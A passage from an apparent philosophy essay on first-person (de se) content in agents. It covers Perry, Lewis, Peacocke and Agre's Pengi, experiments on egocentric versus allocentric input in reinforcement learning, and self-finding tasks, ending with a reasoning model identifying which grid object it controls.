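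In the supermarket, Perry's file on the messy shopper contains the objective that this person should fix the sack. Until he links this file to his Designated Agent file, he can only look for someone to tell. He might notice a man in a mirror and raise an arm to see whether the man raises his. If the man does, Perry links the files. The link changes both his belief and his objective, so he now uses his own hands to fix the sack.

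Molyneux and Teller conclude that a belief counts as *de se* because it is connected to action in this way. They think philosophers have had the explanation backwards in saying that a belief triggers action because it is *de se*. They also object that Lewis explained *de se* belief as ascribing a property to oneself without saying what that involves. The objection seems fair, and their model shows that self-ascription needn't be mysterious.

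The docking policy has only the internal channel and no files. Without files to link, it can't mistake itself for another robot or discover that a robot in a mirror is itself. If a connection to action makes a state *de se*, the policy's distance and bearing readings qualify. However, Molyneux and Teller assume that the files represent things. They explain which representations are *de se*, so someone could accept their whole account and still doubt that the docking policy represents anything.

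Magidor describes a human action that may need even less. Someone intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She forms no intention about her shoulder blade, though it has to move, and perhaps she forms none about herself either. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, accepts this as a case of intentional action without *de se* thought. But he argues that intentional action does require a thought about *now*, because an explanation of an action should include why the person acted then and not at another time. He therefore rejects the common assumption that what holds for "I" must hold for "now".

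### Inner words and the time of day

Ball's *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* uses "now" to argue that a computational mind has no indexical thoughts of the kind that could explain Perry's cases. Such a mind reasons by applying rules to inner symbols, and the rules must treat symbols as different whenever they stand for different things. If it used the same inner "that" for everything, then after pointing out a cat and then a dog, it would conclude that one animal was both.

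Suppose a thinker stores "now it is raining" at two o'clock and "now it is not raining" at three. If the thinker's inference rules treat both "nows" as the same symbol, the thinker will conclude that it was raining and not raining at the same time. To avoid this, the thinker must mark each "now" with the time of the thought. But a "now" marked "two o'clock" behaves just like a name for two o'clock, and its reference no longer depends on context. So an inner "now" either leads to bad reasoning or isn't an indexical.

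Ball concedes that this doesn't work for "I", because a thinker remains the same person throughout an argument. He replies that Perry's "I" cases and "now" cases look like one phenomenon and should have one explanation. Morgan's work gives a reason to doubt that reply, since a thinker has only one self to think about but lives through many times, and it wouldn't be surprising if the two kinds of thought worked differently.

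The docking policy avoids the problem because it stores no observations. Each reading controls the wheels when it arrives, so the policy needs no symbol for the present, just as it needs none for the robot. Similarly, in Millikan's example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, and the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. A policy with a memory has to keep old observations apart from new ones. If a robot reads "20° right", turns 20° to the right and then acts on the old reading again, it will turn past its charger. In the history (o₀, a₀, o₁, …), an observation's place in the sequence separates old from new, as Ball's time marks do.

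Ball also doubts that anyone can define first-person thoughts by what they do, as Molyneux and Teller propose. An intelligent coral that could hardly move might still think that it was hungry, although the thought would have almost none of the effects it has in us. Conversely, a being with a parasite that causes a feeling like hunger might judge that the parasite is hungry, and eat. Its judgement would have much the same causes and effects as "I am hungry", but it would be about the parasite.

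These cases are a problem for a definition meant to cover every possible thinker. They matter less for copies of one policy in similar robots. The copies share their weights and respond alike to the same readings, so we can easily say what the states of A and B have in common, though it would be much harder to say what either has in common with the states of an intelligent coral.

### Does a view include the viewer?

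All these arguments concern thought and action. A separate dispute is about whether, when someone sees a tree in front of her, her experience represents the tree as in front *of her* or just as in front.

Christopher Peacocke, Bermúdez and John Schwenkler take the first option, the self-locating view. John Campbell, Perry and Kristina Musholt take the second, which Mitchell calls the minimal view. They disagree about conscious experience, not the visual processing that leads to it, so neither side's theory applies directly to a policy. Their arguments are still useful because each gives a reason to think that a perspective does or doesn't require a self-representation.

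The self-locating view doesn't require a person to see any part of her own body. Suppose I see a man in a duffel jacket who is in fact my own reflection. If I recognise him as myself, I have made an identification that could have been wrong. On the self-locating view, the "me" in "a man in front of me" is part of what I see whether or not I recognise him, and it doesn't depend on any such identification.

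Campbell defends the minimal view on grounds of economy. He argues that "to the right" and "below" explain what people do as well as "to my right" and "below me" do, so we have no reason to include the perceiver in the content. His opponents offer three reasons for including it.

Peacocke argues that if an experience presents a predator as coming towards me, its correctness depends on me, so I must be part of its content. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, replies that this follows only if the content has to be complete. The content could instead be "the predator is coming towards x", which is true or false of whoever is having the experience. The docking policy's readings are incomplete in the same way, and this does no harm in practice. "Charger 3 metres away" isn't true or false until we specify where it was measured, but the robot can steer by the reading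 even though it leaves this out.

Peacocke's other argument is about combining information. A creature sees a pond to its left and senses that it is running straight ahead. To combine these, it seems to need to register that the *same* creature has the pond on its left and is running. But the docking policy combines distance and bearing by adding d/10 to θ/100. Both readings must come from the same robot, because if an engineer supplied A's distance and B's bearing, the result would be useless to both. The policy can rely on this shared origin without representing it.

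Schwenkler's argument is the hardest for the minimal view to answer. A person sits still inside a rotating drum. At first she sees the drum turning, but after a while the drum seems to stop and she seems to be turning the other way. The natural way to describe this change is that her experience now presents *her* as moving. Mitchell agrees that "to the right" and similar terms can't easily capture the change, and suggests that the experience presents *here* as turning relative to everything in view.

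A robot in the drum would receive the same drifting bearings whether it or the drum was turning, so the docking policy would respond the same way to both. If its designer wanted it to brake only when the robot itself was spinning, she could add a gyroscope. An input of 5° per second from the gyroscope would still need no label for the robot, because a gyroscope only ever measures the rotation of the robot that carries it. A system can therefore respond differently to its own motion and to the motion of its surroundings without a self-representation, though this doesn't tell us what the person in the drum experiences.

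Peacocke himself allows for creatures, which he calls Degree 0, that never represent anything as standing in a relation to themselves. He thinks their contents, such as "that thing is in that direction from here", are enough to explain what they do. The docking policy is at most Degree 0, and arguably lower, since it has no component for "here". A defender of the self-locating view can therefore deny that the policy represents its robot without giving up any claim about human vision.

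### Properties or propositions?

Suppose that robots A and B both read "3 metres, 20° right". Lewis would model what they have in common as a property that each robot might have or lack, or equivalently as a set of centred worlds. Cappelen and Dever take a different view of a similar case, as Miguel Ángel Sebastián reports in the same journal issue as Perry's article. Berit and John are in different places, and each hears a sound on their left. Cappelen and Dever hold that the two share no content, because one hears a sound to Berit's left and the other hears a sound to John's left. They have in common only that each hears a sound to the hearer's own left.

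In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) use agreement to argue against Lewis's view that the objects of belief and knowledge are properties. If David Hume believes that he is Hume, and a madman called Heimson also believes that he is Hume, they ascribe the same property to themselves. But they don't agree, since Hume is right and Heimson is wrong.

Lewis's defenders might say instead that two people agree when their beliefs can't differ in truth value. Then Heimson and a third man, Marcus, would count as agreeing if each believed himself to be Hume, because neither could be Hume, so both beliefs must be false. But they plainly disagree about who Hume is.

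Caie and Ninan then prove a more general result. Suppose Lingens knows who he is but doesn't know whether he is talking to Lauben or Harold. The speaker is in fact Lauben, who believes that he is tired. To agree with Lauben, Lingens needs a belief that is true in exactly the worlds where Lauben is tired, and to agree with Harold, he needs one that is true in exactly the worlds where Harold is tired. No single belief meets both conditions, so Lingens can't know of any belief that it would put him in agreement with the speaker. Yet Lauben can surely tell Lingens that he himself is tired.

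If beliefs are relations to propositions, two people agree when they believe the same one, which is an advantage of the view, though maybe a smaller one than it seems. A listener who doesn't know who is speaking may not know which proposition the speaker believes. And someone who thinks beliefs are relations to properties could say that a listener who believes "the person talking to me is tired" agrees with Lauben well enough for a conversation, even if their beliefs don't match in every possible world.

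Propositions also leave something out, as Caie and Ninan admit. In an example from Robert Stalnaker, Albert is in the kitchen of a house while Boris is down in the basement. Both men know this, and neither is in any doubt about who he is. They therefore believe the same propositions, but only Albert believes that *he himself* is in the kitchen. Caie and Ninan consider two ways to recover the difference:

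- *De re*: for Albert to ascribe a property to himself is for him to believe that Albert has it. Who the believer is makes up the difference. But then nobody can be ignorant of who he is, because "Albert is Albert" is a necessary truth, which their model counts everyone as believing.
- *De dicto*: each person has a first-person way of picking someone out, and there are extra propositions about whom it picks out. This makes such ignorance possible, and they prefer it for that reason.

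The docking policy doesn't force a choice. Its success condition S(π) is a set of centred worlds (w, c). For each centre c we can define

S_c(π) = {w : (w, c) is in S(π)}.

S_A(π) is then an ordinary proposition, true in exactly the worlds where running the policy from A succeeds. We can derive every S_c(π) from S(π), and recover S(π) from all of the S_c(π) if each is labeled with its c. So we can assign either one property to all copies of the policy or a different proposition to each. The weakness of the *de re* option doesn't matter here, because a docking robot has no state that could amount to wondering which robot it is.

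Centred worlds are thus a convenient way to describe what the copies share, but first-person content doesn't have to take that form. Being able to describe an agent this way also doesn't show that it has any content, since we could write down a set of centred worlds for a thermostat too.

### The thermostat

A thermostat turns a heater on whenever the temperature falls below 19 °C. Its sensor and heater are in the same room, and no part of it represents that room. Two thermostats of the same model can give the same reading and turn on their heaters, yet one warms its room while the other fails because a window is open. If an electrician swaps the heaters that the bedroom and kitchen thermostats control, neither thermostat will regulate its own room. The docking policy had all the same features. So if the policy has first-person content, the thermostat seems to have it too, which would make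 the claim trivial.

The objection is a good one, but it is mainly about the word "content". If a thermostat's reading represents the temperature, few would dispute that it represents the temperature at the thermostat's location. It is harder to explain why the reading represents anything, when it might simply be one event in a chain of causes.

One reply appeals to error. Prosser imagines a person who moves objects by willpower. If she tries to move one object and another moves instead, she was mistaken about how she was related to them, and in his words, "The possibility of error implies representation." A policy can go wrong too, as robot C did when it drove into the glass. But a thermostat with a candle under it reads 25 °C in a room at 15 °C and leaves the heater off. We can call this an error because we wanted a warm room, or we can say that the thermostat responded correctly to the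 warm air around it. We have the same choice with robot C, because someone has to decide what counts as success. The possibility of error doesn't distinguish the robot from the thermostat until we know where the standard for success comes from.

A learned function could supply the standard. Millikan holds that abilities differ from mere causal dispositions because they express biological purposes. She isn't discussing machines, but training offers a rough parallel. If a robot was rewarded for docking, training kept the weights that led to docking, and a robot that hits the glass fails at what its weights were selected for. A trained policy therefore meets this condition if selection by reward counts in the same way as selection by evolution.

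This reply has two problems. First, engineers also chose the thermostat's design because it keeps rooms warm, so the thermostat fails the test only if a designer's purposes count for less than a history of trial and error. Second, a programmer could write the docking rule by hand. Her robot would move exactly as a trained one does, but only the trained robot would have content. Some philosophers accept that content depends on history in this way, but that is a strong claim to accept just to deny that a thermostat has content.

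Flexible use is a more demanding test. De Sá Pereira takes it from Evans's Generality Constraint, according to which a thinker can combine any concept she has with any of her other concepts. An infant who can represent that she is in pain, that she is hungry and that she is sleepy has a concept of herself, even if she can't yet say "I". The docking policy fails the test because it can't apply its readings to other robots or use them for anything except setting the wheels. A network that approached the charger when its battery was low and kept away when another robot was using it would be more flexible, but it still wouldn't meet the constraint.

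However, de Sá Pereira uses the constraint to decide which creatures have a *self-concept*. He allows that creatures that fail it can have experiences with a gap where the self would be. So the docking policy's failure confirms that it has no concept of itself, but doesn't show that its readings have no content.

Prosser also mentions a much less demanding standard for belief, on which, roughly, something believes that p if assuming so helps to explain its behaviour. This gives the most sensible verdict on the thermostat, because "on below 19 °C" already explains everything it does and talk of beliefs adds nothing. The same goes for the docking policy, which two short formulas describe completely. But hardly anyone could predict what the traffic network that Cornelisse and colleagues trained will do by reading its 650,000 parameters, while it is easy to predict that each car will head for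 its own destination and try to avoid its neighbours. By this standard, content comes in degrees, and the docking policy is much closer to the thermostat than to the traffic network. The traffic network has a reasonable claim to content, and since its inputs give the positions of things relative to the car it is driving, that content would be first-personal.

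## What does an agent gain from seeing the world relative to itself?

The docking policy needs two numbers to steer, while a robot using a map would need five. Input that is relative to the agent seems to save it work, and programmers have built agents on that assumption since the 1980s. Experiments support this assumption for some tasks but not others, and the results depend heavily on what the input is relative to.

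### The bee I am attacking

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents a program that acts sensibly from moment to moment without an explicit model of its world. The program plays the video game Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees hunt it. A bee can sting the penguin or kick an ice cube at it. The penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube at it.

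Pengi uses *deictic* (pointing) representations. Agre (1988) explains in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* that these pick out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing, as in "the ice cube I am kicking" or "the bee on the other side of this ice cube next to me". A conventional AI program of the time would instead have given each object a name, such as BEE-34, and kept a list of facts about it. *Situated Activity*, a set of lecture notes from Hampshire College, contrasts "the block I'm pushing" with a statement that block 213 is at certain coordinates. Agre and Chapman (1988) point out in *What are plans for?* that BEE-34 always refers to the same bee, while "the bee I am chasing" can refer to different bees at different times.

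Pengi does this with six markers that its visual system can place on things on the screen. Marker 1 sits on the bee that Pengi is currently attacking or avoiding. Marker 2 keeps jumping between moving objects near the penguin, and when it lands on a bee that is closer than the current one, marker 1 moves to that bee. The circuits for attacking take their input from marker 1, so they apply to the new bee without any change. Pengi can't tell two bees apart if they play the same role. Agre counts this as an advantage, because the right action is the same for both, and he connects it with what Perry calls efficiency.

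For a similar reason, the agent needs no variable to stand for itself. A program that worked from a list of named objects might have a rule like "if player x is behind cube y, and cube y is lined up with bee z, then x should kick y". To use the rule, it would have to find values for x, y and z. In Pengi, markers replace y and z, and the program doesn't need to search for x because its output only ever moves one penguin. Agre calls names like "the bee I am attacking" "only theorist's conveniences". They help a reader follow the circuit diagram, but the circuit, a network of several hundred logic gates, doesn't process the word "I".

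Agre considers the objection that a programmer could get the same effect by adding a constant "I" to ordinary logic. He replies that the hard part is keeping track of things, and declaring that a symbol refers to the agent doesn't do that. Millikan made much the same complaint about indexicals.

However, Pengi's self-reference is less implicit than its vocabulary suggests because Pengi, unlike the docking policy, has a component that stands for the figure it controls. Pengi always sees the whole board, including the penguin. At the start of a game, its circuits find the penguin and put marker 0 on it for the whole game. Pengi then finds the closest bee by comparing distances from marker 0. Agre acknowledges that "I" really refers to the penguin, and writes that a more accurate name would be "the ice cube which the penguin I am controlling is kicking".

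Agre (1988), in *Writing and Representation*, doubts whether Pengi's deictic states should count as representations. If they shouldn't, Pengi would be like the thermostat in this respect.

Deictic representation also has a drawback, which Agre illustrates with a story. In a café, a breeze was lifting his newspaper, so he put his coffee mug on it. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper started to blow away. The mug was both "the cup I am drinking from" and "the paperweight holding down my paper", and he hadn't connected the two. In Molyneux and Teller's terms, he had two files on the mug and no link between them. A list that gave every object exactly one name would have prevented the mistake.

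Agre reports that Pengi played Pengo a little better than he did. But Chapman and Agre designed Pengi's circuits by hand, after studying the game closely, so we can't infer from its success whether deictic input makes a task easier to *learn*.

### The block I am looking at

Finney, Gardiol and Oates tested this directly in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013, first presented in 2002). Their agents had to pick up a green block in a simulated world of coloured blocks, after removing any blocks on top of it. An agent received a reward for picking up the green block, a penalty for failed actions such as trying to lift the table, and a smaller penalty for any other step.

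One agent had a full description of the scene, which gave each block's arbitrary number, its colour, its location and the number of the block below it. This agent chose actions such as "pick up block 3". Two other agents had deictic descriptions, based on a movable focus of attention and an extra marker. They chose actions such as "look at something red", "look up" and "pick up the block I am looking at". The first of these perceived only the block in focus and any marker next to it, while the second perceived the same things for every marked block.

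The researchers expected the deictic agents to do better because they don't have to learn the same lesson separately for block 3 and block 7. Their range of possible observations also stays the same when someone adds a block. The first deictic agent had 512 possible observations, and the second had 4,096. A lookup table for the agent with the full description would have needed about 10 billion entries in the smaller of two test worlds and about 3 trillion in the larger.

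With a neural network as the learner, both deictic agents did worse than the one with the full description, and adding a block lowered their performance further. The researchers then tried a method that builds a decision tree and can pick out whichever past observations seem useful. With it, the deictic agents learned faster at first but never did as well as the fully informed agent had with the neural network.

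Finney and colleagues traced much of the problem to exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try random actions, and here a random action could move the focus and completely change the result of the command "pick up the block I am looking at". They ruled out two other explanations, that the deictic agents had more actions to choose from and that they needed longer sequences of actions (nine steps instead of four).

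They also changed the command to pick up the top block of whichever stack was in focus, and removed the commands that moved markers. With these changes, the deictic agents learned as fast as the fully informed agent in the small world and slightly faster in the large one, though in general neither kind of agent found the best possible policy.

Memory only partly helps an agent tell apart situations that look the same. Suppose an agent is looking at a red block. If it has just looked up from the green block, it knows that the red block is in the way. But if it was looking at the table and then chose "look at something red", it can't tell from its history whether the red block is on top of the green one or somewhere else. Even where the history would help, the agent needs to tell such situations apart to learn a good policy, but it can't reliably do so from its past actions until it already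 has one.

This result is sometimes relevant to egocentric sensors, since a robot can turn its camera away from something it needs to see, but it mainly shows the danger of seeing too little. The deictic agents differed from the agent they were compared with in how they picked out blocks, how many they saw at once and what they could do, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered most. A fair test of relative input would vary the frame and keep the amount of information as constant as possible.

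### Food that another animal can see

The perspective-taking experiment by Labash and colleagues comes closer to this. They took the idea from studies in which a subordinate chimpanzee went for food that a dominant one couldn't see. In their grid world, a subordinate agent, the only one that learns, shares a room with a dominant agent and one piece of food. The subordinate loses 1,000 points if it eats the food while the dominant can see it, and gains 1,000 if it eats the food unseen. It also loses 0.1 points for each step.

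The researchers first removed the movement from the task. They trained a network on opening positions, labelled with the right answers, to predict whether the dominant could see the food. With allocentric input, the network was right more than 90 per cent of the time after four passes through the training examples. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83 per cent after twenty passes.

A likely reason is that the subordinate is irrelevant to this question. The dominant and the food can occupy any two squares in a block of 25, and the dominant can face four ways, so there are 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. On a map, an arrangement looks the same wherever the subordinate starts. In the egocentric version, each of the subordinate's 11 possible starting rows puts the dominant and the food in different places in the input. The network therefore has to recognise each arrangement in 11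 positions, which is why the egocentric data set contains 26,400 examples.

Next, the researchers let the subordinate move and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. They tried all four combinations of egocentric or allocentric vision with egocentric or allocentric actions, adjusting the room sizes so that the networks had equal numbers of weights. Only the agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions did well. It took the food in 93.38 per cent of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the cases where it should not have taken it. The figures for the agent with allocentric vision and allocentric actions were 78.49 and 95.89 per cent, and the agent with allocentric vision and egocentric actions did about as well.

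The agent with egocentric vision and compass moves did worst, taking the available food only 32.59 per cent of the time. If the food is straight ahead, the right move could be "north" or "east" depending on the agent's heading, which its input doesn't include. It could in principle have worked out its heading from its last move, because it always started facing east and every move turned it to face the way it went. The network had a memory, but apparently didn't learn to use it for this.

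Egocentric vision was therefore the best or the worst choice, depending on the actions paired with it. The supervised test depended on a relation between the dominant and the food, and centring the frame on the subordinate made the test harder. To choose a step, the agent also needs the relation between the subordinate and the food. Egocentric vision supplies this directly, but the agent needs actions in the same frame to use it.

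Labash and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers to the activity of each layer in the trained networks. In three of the four types of agent, these classifiers reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food. At least two of the less successful types therefore had this information but seem to have had trouble using it to choose their movements.

The researchers caution that this may not apply more widely, because the food was always in view at the start. They compare the task to walking towards a building one can already see. An agent looking for a building across town might do better with a map.

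### Subtracting the player

The most recent evidence comes from Derstroff and colleagues, whose method keeps the list of objects the same and changes only the coordinates. It gives an object at position p the new position R(−φ) · (p − q), where q and φ are the position and heading of an anchor object. It transforms velocities in the same way.

Different scenes can therefore produce the same input, as the robot's two rooms did. In *Asterix*, one of the Atari games in the study, the player collects objects such as cauldrons from several platforms. A cauldron five columns to the player's right is at (0, 5) whichever platform the player is on, so the agent has to learn only once how to respond to it.

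The general proof is short. Turn a whole scene through an angle α and then shift it by b. The object moves to R(α)p + b, the anchor moves to R(α)q + b, and the anchor's heading becomes φ + α. The new input is

R(−φ − α) · [(R(α)p + b) − (R(α)q + b)] = R(−φ − α) · R(α) · (p − q) = R(−φ) · (p − q).

The shift b cancels in the subtraction and the two rotations by α cancel each other, so the agent receives the same input as before. Its policy therefore gives each action the same probability in both scenes, without any extra training.

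The researchers trained each type of agent five times on each of 13 Atari games. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and averaged the middle half of the results. Relative coordinates raised the score from 0.54 to 1.10 for a transformer, a type of network that can process the objects in any order, and from 0.62 to 0.77 for a simpler network that takes the objects in a fixed order. An agent that learned from the raw picture scored 0.69.

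A few games account for much of the difference between the two networks. With relative coordinates, the transformer's average score rose from about 11,000 points to about 214,000 in *Asterix*, but fell from 18 to 13 in *Pong*. The researchers suggest that *Pong* is harder without absolute positions, which is plausible because the paddle moves only along one edge of the screen.

Two further tests changed the games after training. The first shifted everything on the screen by the same amount. The transformer with absolute coordinates lost half its score, and its average in *Pong* fell from 18 to −15. The same model with relative coordinates lost about 1 per cent. The proof shows that this shift does not change a relative agent's input, so the result mainly shows how heavily the other agents had relied on absolute positions.

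The second test altered the games themselves. In *Freeway*, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. Across the altered games, the transformer lost 30 per cent of its score with absolute coordinates and 4 per cent with relative ones. The simpler network lost 62 and 7 per cent. This result is more impressive because the proof doesn't cover such changes. But the agent that learned from the raw picture also lost only 7 per cent, so relative coordinates aren't the only way to get this robustness.

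### Other things to put at the centre

The figures in the Atari games have no meaningful heading, so those experiments test only the subtraction. Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag to test the rotation as well. The player drives around a square arena and tries to catch a fleeing target. Five distractors move in the same way as the target but are worth nothing, and two landmarks stay still. After training, the researchers counted catches in 500 steps, using a different object as the anchor each time.

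| Anchor | Catches, transformer | Catches, simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The proof applies to all four anchors. Shifting the entire arena, landmarks included, would leave the input unchanged whichever anchor was used. But anchoring to a landmark worked no better than using absolute coordinates, so this invariance can't be what makes the player a good anchor.

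Anchoring observations to the player differs from anchoring them to a fixed landmark when the player and target move together. Suppose the player is at (3, 4) and the target is at (5, 7), ignoring headings. With the player as anchor, the target's entry is (2, 3). With a landmark at (2.5, 2.5) as anchor, the player's entry is (0.5, 1.5) and the target's is (2.5, 4.5). If the player and target both move one square right and one up, the target's entry in the player's frame is still (2, 3). Both entries in the landmark's frame change, and the network has to subtract one from the other to recover the same relative position. Because the landmark never moves, its frame is an allocentric frame with a different origin.

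The target is a good anchor because coordinates centred on it still describe where the agent and target are relative to each other. Instead of "the target is ahead and to my right", the input gives the agent's position relative to the target and the direction the agent is heading. The transformer learned almost as well from this input as from the agent-centred version. The simpler network had more trouble, and its results varied widely between training runs.

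In foosball, or table football, the agent controls eleven figures on four rods, so no single figure is the obvious centre for its coordinates. The researchers used the ball as the centre instead. They trained five transformers with ball-relative coordinates and five with absolute ones, each for about 6.6 billion steps, then played every agent of one kind against every agent of the other. The agents with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in these matches.

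The margin makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it is, because a transformer with absolute coordinates was unusually bad at this game. It also lost to the simpler network with absolute coordinates, scoring only 3,895 goals out of 50,000. But that simpler network scored only 330 goals against the ball-relative transformer, so the new agents were clearly strong. According to Derstroff and colleagues, these agents are the first to learn the full game from scratch by playing against themselves.

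When two foosball agents that observe positions relative to the ball play each other, the ball is at (0, 0) for both, so the origin can't determine which team is each agent's own. That must depend on how the input distinguishes the two teams and on which rods each agent's output turns. A relative frame is egocentric only if its origin is the agent, so a ball-relative frame isn't egocentric.

Someone still has to choose the anchor for each game. The researchers recommend the object whose relations to everything else matter most to the agent's decisions. This is often the agent's own body, because the agent acts through it. Pengi's designers also included the agent's current projects in their account of deictic representation. The ball in foosball would fit that account well, as "the ball I am trying to score with".

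### Does faster learning count as evidence?

Prosser claimed that a creature with egocentric information doesn't have to find out where it is. These experiments support his claim and show that the benefit can be large. In Tag, a player with egocentric observations was competent, while one without them could barely catch the target. The results also fit Campbell's argument from economy, because a player's position in its own frame is always zero and so can't help it decide anything.

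Faster learning is not a sign of first-person content, because the gains depend on which relations matter in the task, and relations to the agent are only one kind. The transformer learned Tag almost as well in the target's frame, but this does not suggest that it saw the game from the target's point of view.

The input format affects how hard the policy is to learn, but a network that receives a map can, with enough training, learn to do the subtraction and rotation itself. If it then produces the same outputs as a network with egocentric input, both succeed from the same pairs (w, c), so their success depends on the centre in the same way.

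In the Atari games and Tag, a few lines of code produce the egocentric input before the network runs, a step that a robot with its own camera doesn't need. The code uses the player's position, q, so it contains a variable that stands for the player. If the code is part of the agent, then the agent has something like a self-representation, much as Pengi has marker 0. If it isn't, the network has no self-representation, but only because a programmer has already specified which object is the agent.

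Prosser also claims that action requires an egocentric state, and the agents with maps may be a counterexample. The subordinate with a map and compass moves took more than three quarters of the available food, although its map was in a form that any observer could use. Prosser could reply that its network must have turned the map into an egocentric state. The classifiers that Labash and colleagues fitted can't settle this, because they predicted whether the dominant saw the food. A classifier for the food's direction from the subordinate would be a better test. If it succeeded, researchers would still need to show that the network used this information, by changing it inside the network and seeing whether the subordinate went the wrong way.

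## What if the agent appears in its own observations?

An agent that learns an Atari game from the raw screen has an allocentric view but egocentric actions. The picture doesn't follow the figure the agent controls, which appears as one shape among many, but the agent's buttons move only that figure. The game agent receives o(w), the same picture any onlooker would get, whereas the docking policy received o(w, c), a reading that depended on which robot carried the sensors. In the game, the centre c enters the loop only by determining which figure the agent's output moves.

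Something therefore has to connect one shape on the screen to the buttons. A person new to the game can find the shape by pressing a button and watching what moves. An agent might do the same, or its weights might already connect the buttons to one particular shape as a result of training. The agent would play the game it trained on equally well either way.

### Red, blue and a coin

Suppose a red square, a blue square and a coin are all on one horizontal line. The agent has two buttons, left and right, which move the red square. It earns a point when red reaches the coin, while the blue square wanders about. Let d_red be the distance from red to the coin, positive if the coin is on red's right, and let d_blue be the same for blue. A very simple policy presses right when

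b_red · d_red + b_blue · d_blue

is positive and left when it is negative, where b_red and b_blue are weights that training adjusts.

At first, the agent presses at random. When the coin is to the right of both squares, pressing right helps, and training could strengthen either weight. But when the coin is between the squares, the agent earns the point by using red's distance, not blue's. Training therefore shifts the weight to red until b_blue is close to zero. The agent never has to find out which square it controls, because it controls the red one in every run.

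Suppose the programmer makes the buttons control blue instead of red, without changing the picture or the weights. Red is at position 2, the coin at 5 and blue at 7. The coin is to red's right, so the policy presses right, and blue moves to 8, away from the coin. If red stays still, the policy keeps pressing right until blue reaches the wall. The robots with crossed wires failed in the same way, because a command that suited one body went to another.

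If the programmer varies which square the buttons move during training, from one run to the next, with nothing on the screen to show it, a policy of this form that uses only the latest picture can't do well. By symmetry, neither square should get more weight than the other. With equal weights, the policy steers by the midpoint of the two squares, and whenever the coin is between them, a press that would bring one square closer to the coin would take the other further away. To do better, the agent has to use its history. If it pressed right and only blue moved right, b_blue should be 1 and b_red should be 0 for the rest of the run.

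In this second agent, b is a *self-tag*, a marker that picks out one represented object as the agent itself. The first agent also registers the position of the figure it controls, as Pengi did with marker 0, so it represents more than the docking policy did. But it has no separate marker that could move from red to blue.

To tell the two kinds of agent apart, a researcher can freeze the weights, change which figure the buttons move, and count the presses before the right figure heads for the goal. With frozen weights, the first agent never recovers. A perfect player recovers very fast. Suppose there are four identical squares, and at every press the three that the player doesn't control each take a step up, down, left or right at random. Each of them has a 1 in 4 chance of moving as the player pressed. After t presses, the player has ruled out all three with probability

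(1 − 1/4ᵗ)³,

which is 42 per cent after one press, 82 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. Until then, the player should divide b equally among the squares that have obeyed every press so far. The University of Basel's *Probabilistic Models of the World, Others, and Myself*, a course page, gives an example of this process: the player presses the up arrow and two figures go up, then presses the right arrow and only one of those two goes right.

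### The self-finding games

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues tested people and machines on this problem in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). Their minimal notion of a self is a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, with a tag that marks this body as the one taking the actions. On this view, an agent has to keep working out which body is its own, a process they call self-orienting.

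"Self-orienting in human and machine learning" introduced several "self-finding" tasks based on simple video games, in which players had to identify themselves among a set of candidates to play effectively. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms were far from optimal, even though they excel at much more complex video games.

One would expect this if those algorithms usually rely on a fixed link. In Atari games, the player's figure normally keeps the same appearance and responds to the buttons in the same way, so an agent can get a high score without being able to find itself. The self-finding tasks require that ability, even though they are simpler games.

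The comparison doesn't fully isolate self-finding, though. People have years of practice at working out which cursor or character is theirs. Deep reinforcement-learning algorithms typically start from random weights and improve by small adjustments over many steps, so they would probably be slow to cope with any hidden rule that kept changing. The result shows that success at video games doesn't require self-orienting, but it is weaker evidence that self-orienting is especially hard for a network to learn.

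*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found a more general weakness of this kind when it compared people with deep reinforcement-learning agents on 15 Atari games and then on simplified versions of them. The people, who weren't experts, adapted easily, while the agents' performance dropped. Simplifying a game needn't change which figure the player controls, so these tests don't directly measure self-finding. But they suggest that the agents relied on details of the games they trained on, which could include the shape of the figure they controlled. Some agents are less brittle, as Derstroff and colleagues found with their altered games.

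Another response is to build the missing step into the model of the agent. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* points out that POMDPs, as ordinarily interpreted, don't explicitly represent an agent solving a problem from its own perspective. It defines an extension, the ePOMDP, in which an agent centres itself on one representation of itself and its world and then plans from there. A further layer chooses which representation to use. On two sets of "centering game" tasks, agents built this way reproduced features of this kind of problem solving that other models missed, in particular the difficulty of searching through possible representations of a problem.

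An ordinary POMDP can handle the coin game, because the hidden state can include which square the buttons move. An agent that estimates the hidden state will then estimate that too. The extended model adds an account of how an agent comes to set up its problem around a particular self.

### "DARKBLUE is the agent"

Some later agents do identify which object they control, so the 2023 result no longer holds for machines in general. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave grid games to eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models received each scene as text that listed the objects by colour and position, but didn't reveal which object the model controlled or what any of the objects were for.

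In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 played a game based on *Zelda* with instructions that covered only the available actions and the format of its answers. Before its first move, it produced 12,115 characters of reasoning, mostly about which object it might be. It considered GREEN, then DARKBLUE, which was at (6, 9). It chose "up", and DARKBLUE moved to (6, 8). The model wrote, "That confirms that DARKBLUE is the agent/player character." It then calculated that GREEN was 8 steps away and ORANGE 15, decided to go to GREEN first, and had won the level by step 33.

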